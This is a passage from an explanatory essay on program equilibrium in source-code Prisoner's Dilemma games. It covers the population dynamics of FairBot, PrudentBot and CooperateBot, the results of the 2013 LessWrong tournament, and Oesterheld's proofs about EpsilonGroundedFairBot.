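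One can also treat the shares as a population, where bots that score above average leave more copies. The good mixture is then an unstable equilibrium. Shares near it slowly spiral outward, and for e = 0.1 a linear approximation makes each loop nearly a fifth wider than the last. In the inventor's simulations, with a small e and almost any starting mixture, the population settled into a large cycle. Most of the time it was almost all FairBots. CooperateBots slowly became common, PrudentBots multiplied by exploiting them, and FairBots then replaced the PrudentBots. DefectBots stayed very rare, although a population that starts with nearly all DefectBots stays that way. The inventor hadn't proved that the population settles into this cycle.

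Setting the penalty by how deeply boxes are nested is convenient but not very realistic. Another reader pointed out that proving something about CooperateBot should carry a smaller penalty than proving something about FairBot, and suggested basing the penalty on the proof's length or the time spent finding it. That would change the exact shares.

### Drift towards exploitable bots

When reasoning carries no penalty, CooperateBots can multiply by chance among FairBots until DefectBots can survive by exploiting them, as in the population argument for exploiting CooperateBot. A 2013 objection is that a population of PrudentBots will also end in mutual defection, because PrudentBots fail to punish most kinds of exploitable bot and can drift back into FairBots.

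The disguised CooperateBot cooperates with every bot except those with DefectBot's exact code. It scores 2 against both FairBots and PrudentBots, so its numbers can grow by chance. A DefectBot with reworded code scores 3 against it, and spreads once the disguised bots are in the majority.

CliqueBots are fragile, but they don't have this problem, because any mutant in a population of identical CliqueBots earns at most 1 and dies out.

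The objection is weaker against the plain CooperateBot. In a mixture of FairBots and a share c of CooperateBots, a new PrudentBot earns 2 + c and a new DefectBot earns 1 + 2c. PrudentBot therefore has an advantage over the existing bots as soon as there are any CooperateBots, while DefectBot has one only once c passes 1/2. If both kinds of mutant appear about equally often, PrudentBots will usually spread first. A small population could still lose all its PrudentBots by chance when DefectBots are able to spread, and the objection includes the caveat that the odds depend on the details of the random process.

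### What happened in tournaments

In 2013, LessWrong held a tournament for programs that read each other's source code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, gives a sample entry in the programming language Scheme that cooperates if and only if its opponent cooperates with one particular program that always cooperates. This entry is level 1 of the ladder, except that it simulates its opponent instead of looking for a proof.

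Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The winner defected 80% of the time.

Luck played a large part. Three people submitted programs that always cooperate, and these identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28. The entrant selbram, in *All of selbram's Comments + Replies*, gives the average scores from another 100 runs, which changed the ranking:

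| Entrant | First run | Average of 100 runs | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated with CooperateBot; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Defected every time, though its author meant it to copy its opponent |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Moved at random, usually defecting |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | Moved at random, half and half |
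| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Moved at random, half and half |
| HonoreDB | 23 | 26.43 | Defected if its opponent twice cooperated with a hidden DefectBot; otherwise copied its opponent |
| Three CooperateBots | 24 to 28 | 26.06 to 26.12 | Cooperated every time |

The second-placed program shows that a sanity check can prevent cooperation. selbram had added a test to a copying bot so that it would defect against CooperateBots, random bots and others that don't meaningfully simulate their opponents. He had expected many more copying bots and much more mutual cooperation. The program ended up defecting against everyone, which was nearly the best strategy in this field. All but two of the programs that cooperated with it would always have cooperated with a DefectBot too.

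Oesterheld recalled a tournament winner that contained the right words and defected anyway. If he meant this tournament, his description fits selbram's program better than it fits the official winner. One entry cooperated with selbram's program because that program's code contained the word "quine".

Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBot, which would let it pass a test like the sample entry's before defecting in the real match. Its nine-second wait was meant to make any opponent that ran the program twice exceed the time limit and get 0, while Quinn's program would still get its 1 point. Lowering a rival's score is as good as raising one's own in a contest with a single winner, but it gains nothing in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Several readers complained that the contest had turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a different game.

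HonoreDB's program had the check closest to PrudentBot's, using an obscured DefectBot to make the test harder for opponents to recognise. Its average score was barely above the CooperateBots', but HonoreDB had hurriedly cut the program down after technical trouble, so the low score is weak evidence about the check.

Another entrant started with a simulated form of PrudentBot's two conditions. He then removed the one about DefectBot because he feared that bots that demand kindness towards CooperateBot would punish his program. After three CooperateBots entered, he thought that removing the condition had probably been a mistake. At payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, keeping it would have gained him three points from the CooperateBots, minus one for every partner that switched from mutual cooperation to mutual defection in response. We can't tell from the results whether it would have raised his score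 overall, because his program crashed when it simulated certain opponents.

Some entrants chose CooperateBot deliberately. One had built a test tournament from strategies that people had discussed beforehand, many of which checked for cooperation with CooperateBot, and found that CooperateBot ranked fairly high. Another expected the clever programs to cooperate with CooperateBot but not with each other. Both were reasonable guesses about opponents like level 1, but too few such opponents entered.

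Filan took part in a later tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold. Programs had to be short, and any that ran too long were disqualified. Each person could submit up to three programs, and people could bet on which program would win. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit programs that cooperate with one favourite and defect against everyone else, and to bet on the favourite.

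Oesterheld advises exploiting CooperateBots in such contests, despite his argument from the ladder. He imagines that perhaps 30% of entries do nothing useful, and considers elaborate ladders very unlikely. He would change his mind if he knew that an expert on program equilibrium had written the opponent. He is applying the break-even rule with guesses for u and v, and those guesses depend on who enters.

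### Proofs against simulations

Most of the serious entries in 2013 ran their opponents' code, so the designer of a proof-based bot needs to know how it will play against bots that simulate. EpsilonGroundedFairBot, the copying bot that exits at random with probability ε, comes from Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). The paper compares it with tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move.

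Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that this bot and FairBot cooperate:

1. If PA proves that EpsilonGroundedFairBot cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates. This is FairBot's definition.
2. If FairBot cooperates, EpsilonGroundedFairBot cooperates too, either because of its random exit or because it copies FairBot.
3. PA proves both steps, so it proves "if PA proves that EpsilonGroundedFairBot cooperates, then it cooperates".
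4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that EpsilonGroundedFairBot cooperates. FairBot finds the proof, and both cooperate with certainty.

CIMCIC looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because the second step is already that proof.

However, EpsilonGroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PA+1 can't prove that it defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against EpsilonGroundedFairBot, which defects in return unless its random exit makes it cooperate. PrudentBot averages 1 + 2ε and EpsilonGroundedFairBot averages 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, those averages are 1.10 and 0.95, whereas mutual cooperation would give each bot 2.

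Oesterheld repairs the check by adding a probability threshold θ. The revised PrudentBot requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the revised PrudentBot and EpsilonGroundedFairBot cooperate. Any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, the revised PrudentBot and EpsilonGroundedFairBot then cooperate and form an equilibrium.

The equilibrium also requires that ε isn't too large, since DefectBot would otherwise profit from the random exit. Oesterheld's limit is 2/3 for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, DefectBot averages 1 + 2ε, which is at most 2 if ε is at most 1/2. This matches the threshold for the random ladder, where the author moves up a level with probability r. Both r and 1 − ε, the probability that EpsilonGroundedFairBot runs its opponent, must be at least 1/2.

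PrudentBot's author usually won't know the opponent's ε, but can set θ to 1/2, which covers every ε up to 1/2. CooperateBot still fails the check, because it never defects against DefectBot. A bot that tosses a coin against everyone would now pass, but PrudentBot's main search finds no proof that such a bot cooperates, so PrudentBot defects anyway. The lower threshold makes it a little easier for an unconditional cooperator to disguise itself, since it now has to defect against DefectBot only half the time.
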